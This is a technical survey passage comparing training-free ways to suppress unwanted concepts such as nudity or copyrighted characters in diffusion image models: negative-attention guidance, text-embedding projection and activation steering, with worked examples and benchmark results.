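$R$ is the sum of the absolute values in $\tilde Z$ divided by the same sum for $Z^+$, computed separately at each position in the image. Suppose one position has $Z^+$ = (0.6, −0.4) and $Z^-$ = (0.2, −0.6), with $\phi=5$, $R_{\max}=2.5$ and $\alpha=0.25$. The extrapolation gives (2.6, 0.6), which is 3.2 times as large as $Z^+$ by this measure. Shrinking it to 2.5 times gives (2.03, 0.47), and blending that with $Z^+$ gives (0.96, −0.18). The output can't exceed $\alpha R_{\max}+1-\alpha$ times the size of $Z^+$, about 1.4 times here, however large $\phi$ becomes.

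Chen and colleagues tested NAG on seven models that run without guidance, six of them with eight steps or fewer. The CLIP score rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points (on a scale of 100) and FID fell on every model. The negative prompt was always "Low resolution, blurry", so the results show that NAG improves pictures without breaking them but give little evidence of how reliably it removes an object. Chen and colleagues also show cases where it fails to suppress a concept fully.

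Guo and Du measured removal directly. Their method, Value Sign Flip (VSF), puts the tokens of both prompts into the same attention calculation and reverses the sign of the negative tokens' values:

$$Z^{\text{VSF}}=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^+,K^-]^T}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V^+\\-\alpha V^-\end{bmatrix}=W Z^+-\alpha(1-W)Z^- .$$

$W$ is the share of a patch's attention that goes to the prompt, so the subtraction is strongest in patches that attend most to the unwanted content. When the negative prompt was "umbrella", these were the patches above people's heads. In models with joint attention layers, text tokens also attend to one another. Guo and Du therefore duplicate the negative tokens and mask the attention so that the reversed copy affects only the image.

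They tested the methods on 200 deliberately hard pairs of prompts, such as a bicycle with "wheels" as the negative prompt, and had a vision-language model judge the images. The table gives the share of images that lacked the unwanted element, the share that still showed the requested subject, and a quality score. "NAG, retuned" uses settings that Guo and Du chose for stronger removal.

| Method | Element absent | Subject present | Quality |
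|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 0.195 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| NAG | 0.220 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| NAG, retuned | 0.320 | 0.975 | 0.901 |
| NASA | 0.380 | 0.970 | 0.867 |
| VSF, quality setting | 0.420 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| VSF, strong setting | 0.545 | 0.870 | 0.952 |
| Ordinary negative prompt, 28 steps | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.956 |

With its default settings, NAG removed barely more than no negative guidance. VSF did better than an ordinary negative prompt in a 28-step model, but even its strong setting left the unwanted element in almost half the images. NASA scored below 0.9 on quality, which Guo and Du count as visible degradation. They designed both the benchmark and the winning method, and re-implemented NASA because its code was not public.

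These are ordinary requests, but an adversarial prompt could expose another difference between the methods. If the prompt and the negative prompt produce the same attention output, NAG's extrapolation adds nothing and the layer returns $Z^+$ unchanged, so the concept keeps its full influence. NASA would return $(1-\phi)Z^+$, a weakened version. In VSF, a patch that divides its attention equally between the two prompts would receive $\tfrac12(1-\alpha)Z^+$, which is zero at $\alpha=1$. Judging by the algebra alone, NAG is the most vulnerable of the three to the kind of collapse that Jain and colleagues found in ordinary negative prompting.

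## How changing the text embedding removes a concept

A change to the text embedding takes effect before the denoiser makes any prediction, so it doesn't depend on a difference between two predictions, which can shrink to almost nothing. It also still works in a distilled model that runs without guidance. In Stable Diffusion, the embedding consists of 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. Editing them works only if they contain the concept.

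### Orthogonal projection

The simplest edit subtracts the part of a vector that points in the concept's direction. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and the concept's direction were $c=(0.8,\,0.6)$, which has length one. A word with embedding $(2,\,1)$ has a component of $2\times0.8+1\times0.6=2.2$ along $c$. Subtracting $2.2\,c=(1.76,\,1.32)$ leaves $(0.24,\,-0.32)$, which is at right angles to $c$. A word with embedding $(1,\,-1)$ has a component of only 0.2, so it moves only slightly, to $(0.84,\,-1.12)$.

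A single direction rarely covers something as broad as nudity. The editor can instead take the embeddings of several phrases as the columns of a matrix $C$. The combinations of these columns form a subspace, and

$$P_C=C\,(C^TC)^{-1}C^T$$

gives the part of any vector that lies in it. Multiplying a vector by $I-P_C$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, removes that part.

### SAFREE

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies this projection only to selected tokens. For nudity, the columns of $C$ are the embeddings of phrases such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". *SAFREE* edits embeddings rather than words because the text encoder maps an adversarial prompt into the same space even when the prompt is gibberish to a human reader.

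To find the tokens that carry the concept, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time and averages the embeddings of the rest. If $\bar p_{\setminus i}$ is the average without token $i$, its distance from the concept's subspace is

$$d_i=\|(I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\|_2 .$$

If the distance between the prompt and the concept grows when a token is missing, that token was bringing the prompt closer to the concept. SAFREE selects a token when $d_i$, the distance with that token missing, exceeds the mean of the other distances by more than 1 per cent. With distances of 10.0, 10.0, 10.4 and 10.1, only the third token qualifies.

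Each selected token's embedding $p_i$ then becomes $P_{\mathcal I}(I-P_C)\,p_i$. The matrix $P_{\mathcal I}$, which is applied last, projects onto the space that the averages span, so the result is still a mixture of the prompt's own token embeddings. This keeps the edited prompt coherent, but it can bring back a little of the concept because the two spaces are not at right angles. In the two-number example, projecting $(0.24,\,-0.32)$ onto the line through $(2,\,1)$ gives about $(0.06,\,0.03)$, whose component along $c$ is 3 per cent of the original.

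The next formula sets how many denoising steps use the changed embedding:

$$t'=10\cdot\operatorname{sigmoid}\bigl(1-\cos(p,\,p_{\text{proj}})\bigr),$$

where $p_{\text{proj}}$ is the prompt with every token projected. Yoon and colleagues intend this to strengthen the filter for harmful prompts and relax it for harmless ones. The range is narrow, though. These projections never turn a vector through more than a right angle, so the cosine lies between 0 and 1 and $t'$ between 5 and 7.3. If the count starts at the beginning of a 50-step run, the original embedding, unwanted words included, conditions more than 40 of the steps.

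All of this happens once per prompt. The remaining component is a filter that works on the denoiser's features during sampling. It takes the Fourier transform of the features under the original and changed embeddings and compares the low frequencies, which hold the overall layout and colour. If a low-frequency component is larger under the changed embedding, the filter multiplies it by a factor below 1. (One sentence in the paper describes damping the smaller components instead, but the equation damps the larger ones.) The denoiser has to do extra work because the comparison requires features under both embeddings.

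Yoon and colleagues tested the components on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives attack success rates as percentages and FID measured against the unmodified model's images.

| Version | P4D | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 98.7 | 95.7 | – |
| Selected tokens replaced by an empty embedding | 43.0 | 51.2 | 37.6 |
| Selected tokens projected | 41.7 | 59.7 | 36.5 |
| Projection, limited steps | 46.1 | 59.8 | 36.1 |
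| Projection, Fourier filter | 41.0 | 58.8 | 42.2 |
| All components | 38.4 | 58.5 | 36.4 |

Most of the protection comes from finding the tokens. On MMA-Diffusion, blanking them out stopped more attacks than projecting them, but slightly reduced image quality. Adding the two later components to projection stopped only 5 more of the 151 P4D prompts. Other teams' measurements of SAFREE differ from these, sometimes widely.

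### Concept Steerers

A phrase's embedding contains more than the concept, for instance whatever all short phrases have in common. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, therefore pass it through a sparse autoencoder first. They train the SAE on activations from the tenth of the text encoder's 12 layers, using the I2P prompts. For an activation $x$, it computes

$$z=\text{Top-}k\bigl(\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}} .$$

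The encoder turns 768 numbers into 3,072 features. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, Top-$k$ keeps the 32 largest, and the decoder uses those to approximate $x$.

After this one training run, a new concept needs only a name. For nudity the name is a list of words such as "naked, nude, bare". The text encoder turns it into an activation $x_C$, and the SAE turns that into a direction:

$$v=W_{\text{dec}}\operatorname{ENC}(x_C),\qquad x_{\text{steered}}=x+\lambda v .$$

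A negative $\lambda$ suppresses the concept. Kim and Ghadiyaram use −0.5 on I2P and −0.7 on adversarial prompts.

The paper presents the features as separate, interpretable concepts that can be adjusted precisely. But its steering method omits the Top-$k$ step, because that step discards information needed for both concept removal and image quality. Any number of the 3,072 features can then contribute to $v$, so the intervention is much less selective than the sparse training suggests.

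Kim and Ghadiyaram also tried adding $\lambda x_C$ directly, without an SAE, but the pictures kept some unsafe content or lost quality. Two variants that subtracted either the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ or the SAE's reconstruction error also failed. Kim and Ghadiyaram conclude that no linear shortcut can replace the SAE. But $v$ is by definition $x_C$ minus both the bias and the error, and every version they tried left in at least one of the two. The comparison therefore shows only that both must be subtracted.

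The equation above covers only the prompt. eval-learn's *Concept Steerers*, the documentation for a toolkit that reimplements the method, describes adding the vector to the prompt's embedding and subtracting it from the unconditional embedding (the empty prompt's) used in classifier-free guidance. With a negative $\lambda$, this removes some of the concept from the prompt and adds some to the empty prompt, which then acts as a weak negative prompt.

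A rough calculation shows why the signs should differ. Let $g$ be the change in predicted noise when $v$ is added to the text, and assume that it is the same in both branches and proportional to $\lambda$. The guided prediction then shifts by

$$s\,\lambda g-(s-1)(-\lambda g)=(2s-1)\,\lambda g .$$

At a guidance scale of 7.5 and $\lambda=-0.5$, this subtracts 7 copies of $g$. Steering the prompt alone would subtract 3.75 copies, and adding the same vector to both branches would subtract half a copy. In a distilled model, where $s=1$, only the steering on the prompt has an effect, and it subtracts half a copy.

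eval-learn places the addition in each denoising step. The text encoder runs only once per prompt, however, so the steering needs computing only once, and the direction for a given concept can be stored and reused. This explains why the method adds very little time. The toolkit also counts suppression as positive, with a default of 1.0 and suggested increases to 5 or 10, so its settings are not interchangeable with those in the paper.

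### When the concept spreads over many tokens

SAFREE's token test depends on a few tokens standing out. If every word of a prompt contributes equally to a sexual scene, leaving out any one of them changes the distance by the same amount, so none exceeds the mean by 1 per cent. Prompt length also matters, because leaving out one token of six moves the average by a fifth of the gap between that token and the mean, while leaving out one of 60 moves it by a fifty-ninth. The same threshold could therefore catch a word in a short prompt and miss it in a long one.

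Even a concept named by one word also affects the vectors of other tokens. Stable Diffusion pads each prompt to 77 tokens with copies of an end-of-text marker, and Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) found in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* that these padding vectors carry the meaning of the whole prompt. They used the prompt "a man without glasses", for which the model usually draws glasses. The glasses remained when they set only the "glasses" vector or only the padding vectors to zero. Zeroing both removed the glasses but often changed the rest of the image.

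Li and colleagues' gentler edit puts the unwanted word's vector and all the padding vectors into one matrix $\chi$ and computes its singular value decomposition, $\chi=U\Sigma V^T$. This splits the matrix into independent patterns, each with a singular value $\sigma$ for its size. The padding vectors are nearly copies of one another, so what they share shows up as a few large values. The edit replaces each value with

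$$\hat\sigma=e^{-\sigma}\sigma$$

and rebuilds the matrix. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and survives almost intact, while a value of 10 becomes 0.0005. This takes one decomposition per prompt. The weakness is that the padding also repeats the wanted content, so the largest patterns may contain the man as well as the glasses.

A second stage corrects for this during sampling. Let $A$ be a cross-attention map under the original embedding and $\hat A$ the same map under the edited one, with a superscript + for the wanted words and − for the unwanted. The sampler adjusts the embedding to reduce

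$$\mathcal L=\|\hat A^{+}-A^{+}\|^2-0.5\,\|\hat A^{-}-A^{-}\|^2 ,$$

which holds attention to the wanted words in place and drives attention to the unwanted ones away from its old pattern. It makes 10 adjustments in each of the first 20 steps. Each requires a gradient through the denoiser, and the whole process takes about 35 seconds per image.

Most of the effect comes from this second stage. On 100 captions with a randomly chosen unwanted object, an object detector's score fell from 0.451 to 0.367 after the decomposition alone and to 0.132 after both stages. A plain negative prompt alone reached 0.141. The difference was much larger for cars, where Li and colleagues' method scored 0.042 and the negative prompt scored 0.513.

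Nudity is a more diffuse concept than glasses. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, argue that it often arises from a combination of cues, such as posture and how much skin is exposed, which the encoder combines only in its later layers. Kim and Ghadiyaram's results for violence fit this account, since the attack success rate was 83.86 per cent with the SAE on the eighth layer and 43.73 per cent with it on the tenth. Lee and colleagues edit the encoder's weights instead. They found that a formula applied to the first layer cut the nudity rate on 931 I2P prompts from 24.81 to 7.09 per cent but lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions from 0.310 to 0.273. Their own method also changes only the first block, but trains it using the last block's output.

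### When the prompt only implies the concept

A prompt for a photo of Steve Jobs tends to produce glasses even though it doesn't mention them. *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content* measures how much the name's embedding already encodes glasses. It projects the end-of-text vectors for "Steve Jobs with glasses" and "Steve Jobs" to attention keys, then divides the length of their difference by the length of the "Steve Jobs" key. The ratio was 0.637 for "Steve Jobs" and 1.038 for "man", so adding "with glasses" changes the name's key proportionally less. This suggests that the name already encodes glasses, but any added phrase might change a specific name less than it changes "man".

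SAFREE could select only the name here, and projecting it might damage the likeness. The delta method instead adds 1.3 times the difference vector when computing keys, which attracts attention from the patches where glasses would appear, and subtracts the same amount when computing values, so those patches receive less of the concept. It computes this shift once per prompt, but it also blends the old and new latents during sampling to protect the rest of the picture. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, its images scored 0.697, compared with 0.528 for negative prompts and 0.502 for Li and colleagues' method. SEGA changed the pictures less, scoring 0.755.

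The delta method still requires someone to name the glasses in advance and decide to remove them. But a harmless prompt can lead to an unsafe image, and *SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "a person near a bathtub". Its detector therefore receives the latent and the timestep as well as the text embedding, and it runs at every step.

When the detector flags a step, a second part of the same small network predicts a direction $\Delta$, a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a mask $m$ for each token. The new embedding is

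$$\hat p=p+\alpha\,\|p\|\,\frac{m\Delta}{\|m\Delta\|+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A token at $(3,\,4)$ has length 5. With a direction of $(0.6,\,-0.8)$ and $\alpha=0.4$, it moves two units, to $(4.2,\,2.4)$. The sampler then keeps the changed embedding for a fixed number of steps so that the detector doesn't switch it on and off.

Liu and colleagues say the mask confines the change to the unsafe words. However, $m$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so it cancels unless it is almost zero. A token with a mask value of 0.1 moves as far as one with a value of 1, so the localisation must come mostly from $\alpha$.

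The network trains on pairs of prompts that differ only in the unsafe concept, and learns to predict the difference between their embeddings. Using such a difference directly removed nudity from only 14.27 per cent of test images, while using the network's predicted direction, before any scaling, removed it from 60.40 per cent. Liu and colleagues report that the network adds less than 1.5 per cent to latency.

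SafeRedir also reports how much the latent contributes to detection. On MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts, a detector given only the text was right at 51.68 per cent of steps, and one given all three inputs at 74.72 per cent. Under the rule SafeRedir uses, where one flagged step is enough, the rates were 93.50 and 99.60 per cent, so the per-step figures overstate the benefit. The text-only results are also odd, because a detector whose input never changes should give the same answer at every step. A detector given only the latent does little better than guessing in the early steps, when the latent is nearly pure noise.

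*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses the partly generated image to guide changes to the text embedding, without training a detector of this kind. During sampling, it estimates the final image, evaluates a safety function on that estimate, and adjusts the embedding based on the result.

### When harmless words lie close to the concept

Projection removes whatever lies in the concept's subspace, whether or not it is harmful. In the two-number example, a harmless word at $(1,\,1)$ would shrink to $(-0.12,\,0.16)$, about a seventh of its original length. SAFREE's selection rule gives harmless words limited protection. It compares a prompt's tokens with one another rather than with a fixed distance, so it can still select the token closest to the concept in a harmless prompt.

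Yoon and colleagues suppressed the style of the painter Kelly McKernan and used LPIPS, a perceptual distance between two images, to measure how much each picture changed. Pictures in other artists' styles changed almost as much as pictures in McKernan's, with an average of 0.39 against 0.40. The other artists' styles mostly survived, since GPT-4o still recognised them 78 per cent of the time, down from 83. With UCE, the closed-form weight edit, the other artists' pictures changed by only 0.03, but McKernan's style remained as recognisable as before.

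Concept Steerers has no selection step and applies the same shift to every prompt. Kim and Ghadiyaram report an FID of 18.67 on COCO captions, versus 16.71 for the unmodified model. Prompts about breastfeeding, swimming lessons or classical sculpture would be a harder test than these everyday captions.

SafeRedir changes the embedding only when its detector flags a step, but the detector checks every step and could wrongly flag any of them. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of steps, each independently, about 39 per cent of harmless 50-step runs would be redirected at least once. Real errors cluster in particular prompts, so the true figure would be lower. Liu and colleagues list suppressing harmless requests among the method's main risks.

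## How steering activations removes a concept

Every patch of the image receives the same text embedding, so an edit to the embedding applies to the whole picture. The denoiser's activations differ from patch to patch, so a method that edits them can act where the cartoon dog Snoopy is forming without changing the lawn around it.

### CASteer

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) steers the outputs of the cross-attention layers. The paper proves that, for small changes of equal size, the best change to these outputs suppresses a concept at least as well as the best change to the text embedding. A method that works on the outputs can directly make any change that an embedding edit would cause there. Most changes to the outputs can't be produced by editing the embedding, because in Stable Diffusion a single layer's output can hold 64 × 64 × 320 numbers, about 1.3 million, while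 the embedding has only 59,136. However, the proof compares the best possible changes, and CASteer makes a much simpler one.

It starts from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. One pair for Snoopy is "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird), and one for nudity is "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach". The model generates an image from each prompt, using the same random seed within a pair, and CASteer records the output of every cross-attention layer at every step. It then averages these outputs over all patches and all pairs. If $\bar a^{+}$ is the average with the concept and $\bar a^{-}$ the average without it, the steering vector for that layer and step is

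$$v=\frac{\bar a^{+}-\bar a^{-}}{\|\bar a^{+}-\bar a^{-}\|_2}.$$

The paper's formula divides the vector by the square of its length, but the method's later steps require a vector of length one. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, so a run of 50 steps uses 800 vectors, one for each layer at each step.

The subtraction doesn't completely cancel what the two prompts share, such as the girl and the beach. Gaintseva and colleagues checked what the vectors contain by feeding them to the model in place of the real cross-attention outputs. Vectors for "hat", which came from pairs such as "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", produced pictures of girls wearing hats. Removing the hat vector could therefore also slightly suppress the girl.

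The simplest way to use a steering vector is to subtract a fixed multiple of it from every patch. This worked poorly, because the right amount varies between prompts and between patches. Subtracting two copies everywhere lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy only from 78.5 to 72.7, and the same setting for nudity raised the FID on COCO captions from 14 to 55. CASteer instead measures how much of the concept each patch contains, using the dot product of its activation $a$ with the steering vector, and subtracts in proportion:

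$$a'=a-\beta\,\langle v,a\rangle\,v .$$

This lowered the Snoopy score to 45.8 and left the FID at 13. The measurement depends on the activations rather than the words, so the rule can also remove Mickey Mouse when the prompt asks for "a mouse from Disneyland".

Suppose a patch has the activation $(3,4)$ and the steering vector is $(1,0)$. Their dot product is 3. Steering at strength $\beta=1$ gives $(0,4)$, which contains none of the concept. Steering at $\beta=2$ gives $(-3,4)$, the mirror image of the original. Gaintseva and colleagues use 2 by default because a reflection preserves length, so the later layers receive activations of the usual size. Here $(3,4)$ and $(-3,4)$ both have length 5, while $(0,4)$ has length 4. However, the reflection also leaves the patch with as much of the opposite direction as it had of the concept.

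### Clipping as a gate

A reflection can also put the concept into a patch. If the activation is $(-3,4)$, the dot product is −3, and the rule at strength 2 turns it into $(3,4)$. CASteer prevents this by clipping the dot product at zero:

$$a'=a-\beta\,\max(\langle v,a\rangle,0)\,v .$$

The patch at $(-3,4)$ now stays unchanged. Clipping is a gate that works separately for each patch, layer and step. Without it, nudity suppression on the newer models SDXL and SANA weakened again at high strengths, probably because of such reversals. However, the unclipped rule is a fixed matrix multiplication, so users can merge it into the weights.

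Zero is a low threshold for a gate. If the activations of unrelated patches pointed in random directions, about half would have a positive dot product with the steering vector and so would pass the gate. When the dot product is small, the subtraction is also small and does little harm. The subtraction does damage when a concept that should be kept has a large component along the steering vector.

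To remove several related concepts at once, such as seven kinds of inappropriate content, Gaintseva and colleagues average the concepts' steering vectors. They expect averaging to work poorly for unrelated concepts. Suppose two concepts have the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. These average to $(0.5,0.5)$, or $(0.71,0.71)$ when scaled to length one. Removing this direction at strength 1 moves a patch at $(3,0)$, which contains only the first concept, to $(1.5,-1.5)$. Half of the first concept remains, and the second coordinate changes even though the patch didn't contain the second concept. For unrelated concepts, Gaintseva and colleagues instead make the vectors perpendicular to one another and apply them in turn.

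### When a retained concept shares the direction

In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the gate makes mistakes. They suppressed Sonic, a video-game hedgehog, while trying to leave Snoopy unchanged. With the default threshold, the gate fired on 65 per cent of the Snoopy activations and missed 21 per cent of the Sonic ones. Steering along Sonic's direction turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

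These percentages cover one pair of characters and measure only how often the gate fires, not how much it subtracts. Some of the missed activations may come from the background of the Sonic pictures, where missing them would be correct. But the altered Snoopy shows that at least some false firings matter. No threshold could fully separate the two groups, because their scores overlap.

RASteer changes the direction instead. It needs a list of retained concepts and computes a steering vector for each of them in the same way as for the target. It stacks these vectors as the columns of a matrix $R$, and the singular value decomposition of $R$ provides a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $U$, that span the same space. This is the retain subspace. The part of the target's vector $v$ that lies inside it is $UU^Tv$, and the overlap is the squared length of that part:

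$$o=\|U^Tv\|^2 .$$

An overlap of 0 means that the target shares nothing with the retained concepts, and an overlap of 1 means that its direction lies entirely within their subspace. RASteer removes a fraction $\lambda$ of the shared part and rescales the result to length one:

$$d=\frac{(I-\lambda UU^T)\,v}{\|(I-\lambda UU^T)\,v\|},\qquad \lambda=1-o .$$

The new direction $d$ then replaces $v$ in CASteer's clipped rule. All of this happens before generation, so RASteer does no more work than CASteer at run time.

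Removing the whole shared part ($\lambda=1$) would protect the retained concepts best, but it can leave too much of the target. Suppose the retain subspace is the horizontal axis and the target's vector is $(0.71,0.71)$, which gives an overlap of 0.5. The adaptive rule then removes half of the shared part, leaving $(0.35,0.71)$, or $(0.45,0.89)$ when scaled to length one. The table compares the choices at strength 2. Its last two columns show the effect on an activation that contains only the retained concept, $(3,0)$, and on one that points along the target's vector, $(2.12,2.12)$.

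| Shared part removed | Steering direction | Alignment with $v$ | Retained activation becomes | Target activation becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CASteer) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 | (0, −3.00) | (−2.12, −2.12) |
| All | (0, 1.00) | 0.71 | (3.00, 0) | (2.12, −2.12) |
| Half (adaptive rule) | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.95 | (1.80, −2.40) | (−0.42, −2.97) |

CASteer's original direction erases the retained activation. Fully removing the shared part from the direction leaves that activation untouched, but the target then keeps everything it shares with the retained concept, which is why Snoopy stayed recognisable in one of Wu and colleagues' pictures. The adaptive rule is a compromise that protects the retained concept least when the two concepts are hardest to separate. At an overlap of 0.9, it removes only a tenth of the shared part, and the component of the direction inside the retain subspace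 falls only from 0.95 to 0.94.

Wu and colleagues' tests support the retain subspace more clearly than the adaptive rule. When they suppressed Snoopy, a CLIP-based classifier still recognised the character in 25.4 per cent of images with the original direction, 12.1 per cent with full removal and 10.8 per cent with the adaptive rule. For Van Gogh's style, the figures were 51.7, 11.2 and 32.9 per cent, so full removal did much better than the adaptive rule by this measure, and it also changed the retained concepts less. Wu and colleagues still prefer the adaptive rule because its images matched the suppressed concept's name less closely by CLIP score.

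The character and style tests also give RASteer an advantage, because the concepts they check for retention are the ones on its list. For nudity, the list has only six everyday entries: person, dog, car, pizza, train and bench. RASteer still changed images generated from COCO captions slightly less than CASteer did, with an average perceptual distance from the original images of 0.304 against 0.351. Some of the protection therefore seems to extend beyond the list.

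### SAeUron

The difference between two average activations can mix several concepts into one vector, as in the example of the girls in hats. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate those concepts before steering. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram) uses an SAE in the text encoder, and *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses one in the denoiser.

Cywiński and Deja trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 already fine-tuned on the 20 kinds of object and 50 styles in the UnlearnCanvas benchmark. Each SAE works on the output of one cross-attention block in the denoiser. They chose the two blocks by switching off blocks one at a time. Switching off one damaged objects the most, and switching off another almost entirely removed the style. The 81,600 training prompts consist of 80 for each object, each used once without a style and once in each of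 the 50 styles. At each of 50 steps, the block outputs a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,280 numbers each. The SAE has 20,480 features and uses about 32 of them to approximate each patch.

Training involves no concept labels, so a separate step has to find the features that belong to the concept. Let $\mu_i(D)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ over a set of examples $D$ at a given step. With $D_c$ for examples that contain the concept and $D_{\neg c}$ for examples that don't, the feature's score is

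$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(D_c)}-\frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j\mu_j(D_{\neg c})}.$$

A feature that accounts for 6 per cent of all activation in pictures of cats and 0.5 per cent elsewhere scores 0.055. A feature for fur in general might account for 6 per cent in pictures of cats and 5 per cent elsewhere, and would score only 0.01. SAeUron selects the features that score above a very high percentile, which leaves one feature at each step for styles and an average of 1.9 for objects.

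During generation, the SAE encodes each patch. If the activation $f_i$ of a selected feature exceeds its average over the whole set of examples, SAeUron replaces it with

$$f_i'=\gamma\,\mu_i(D_c)\,f_i ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a negative multiplier. The comparison with the average is a gate, with a higher threshold than CASteer's. If the feature's activation is 4, its average on concept images is 2 and $\gamma=-1$, the new value is −8. Cywiński and Deja describe the multiplier as normalised by the average, but their equation multiplies by the average where normalising would mean dividing. The same $\gamma$ therefore acts more strongly on features that are usually strong. They use −1 for every style and tune the value for each object, between −1 and −30.

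The decoder then has to turn the features back into an activation, and this is where an SAE can do damage of its own. The two SAEs leave 18 and 20 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. If the decoder's output simply replaced the original activation, that loss would affect every patch at every step, even in a picture of a bus. SAeUron avoids this by adding back the reconstruction error, the difference between the original activation $x$ and the SAE's unedited approximation $\hat x$. (The pseudocode instead adds a difference between two sets of features, which has 20,480 numbers where the activation has 1,280, so this must be a slip.) If $d_i$ is the decoder's direction for feature $i$, the approximation cancels out and leaves

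$$x'=x-\sum_i\bigl(1-\gamma\,\mu_i(D_c)\bigr)\,f_i\,d_i ,$$

where the sum covers only the selected features that pass the gate. When none pass, the activation doesn't change at all. In the example above, the rule subtracts 12 copies of $d_i$ and so takes the feature from 4 to −8. Written this way, SAeUron resembles CASteer: it subtracts a direction in proportion to how strongly the patch expresses it. The main difference is that the direction comes from the SAE. Adding back the error has a cost too, because it also restores any part of the concept that the SAE failed to represent.

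A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is less effective at removing concepts that were missing from its training data. Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on half of the styles and then tried to remove all of them. The target style disappeared from 99.76 per cent of images when it was in the training data and from 51.00 per cent when it was not. Later work adds concept information to the training. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains its SAE with supervision, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a contrastive objective that pushes the features of different concepts apart.

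SAE features can overlap as well. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the sensitive features from an activation, encodes the result again and looks for other features whose values have shifted. It treats the features that shift most as harmless and protects them by removing their directions entirely from the vector to be subtracted. This resembles RASteer's full removal but needs no list of retained concepts. But these features count as harmless only because they ranked too low to count as sensitive, so if one carries some of the nudity, the method protects that too.

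### SHIFT and ActErase

CASteer's rule depends on separate cross-attention layers, but FLUX has joint attention layers instead. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Kuznetsov and Alanov, 2026) therefore steers the text tokens as they leave these layers. It also shifts the pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole prompt. Because SHIFT changes text tokens instead of image patches, it can't confine its effect to part of the picture the way CASteer does, so removing a person's hat or glasses can change the background too.

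Its gate is a small classifier, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the plane that best separates activations with the concept from those without it. If the classifier puts the probability of the concept at $p$, SHIFT multiplies the basic steering strength by

$$\eta=\frac{1}{1-p}-1=\frac{p}{1-p},$$

leaving aside a tiny constant in the denominator and an upper limit. These are the odds that the concept is present, the same factor that appears in Takagi and Sugiyama's exact formula for excluding a concept. The resemblance is only partial, because SHIFT estimates $p$ from a small set of prompts and moves an activation instead of the noise prediction. Still, the classifier improved both removal and image quality. At the same basic strength on the distilled model FLUX.1 [schnell], it reduced the number of exposed body parts detected from 230 to 122, and FID fell from 71.1 to 68.7.

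The classifier was less useful for finding steering directions. When Konovalova and colleagues steered perpendicular to its separating plane, the CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 28.3 to 23.9. Simple mean differences, computed separately for each token, lowered it to 15.9. They also found that one vector for all steps worked as well as a different vector for each step, at least in this four-step model.

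Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, replace activations instead of subtracting a direction. They work in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention has mixed information between positions. A run with the concept and a run without it provide an importance score for each activation. A mask $M$ marks the entries that matter in both runs but matter more when the concept is present. During later generations, the marked entries receive stored averages from the run without the concept:

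$$x'=M\odot x_{\text{avg}}+(1-M)\odot x .$$

If the activation is $(5,1,4)$, the stored average is $(2,1,3)$ and the mask marks only the first entry, the result is $(2,1,4)$. The user doesn't set a steering strength but has to choose how much the mask covers. Replacing every entry removed all detected nudity but ruined the pictures, raising the FID from 17.00 for the unmodified model to 84.57. The formula has no gate, so the marked entries change even when the new prompt is unrelated to the concept. Suppressing several concepts means combining their masks, which replaces more of the activations in every picture.

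Two studies disagree about where to intervene. When Sun and colleagues replaced feed-forward activations, images generated from the I2P prompts still showed 6 exposed body parts, compared with 206 when they used the same settings in the cross-attention layers. Gaintseva and colleagues, who use subtraction instead, found that steering anything outside the cross-attention layers produced images unlike the model's normal output. The two operations may suit different layers. A replacement inserts values that the layer produced in a real run, so each entry stays within its usual range, while a subtraction can push an activation outside it. Cross-attention might also have done better in Sun and colleagues' test with settings chosen for it.

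### What each method needs in advance

All of these methods need preparation before they can suppress a concept.

| Method | Needed in advance | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| CASteer | 50 prompt pairs for a character, 210 for nudity | 7 or 28 minutes |
| RASteer | Prompt pairs for the target and for each retained concept | – |
| SAeUron | An SAE trained on 81,600 prompts, then examples with and without the concept | 28 hours (objects), 59 hours (styles) |
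| SHIFT | 20 prompt pairs for an object or style, 135 for nudity, and a trained classifier | – |
| ActErase | Prompts with and without the concept, stored activations and a mask | 5 minutes |

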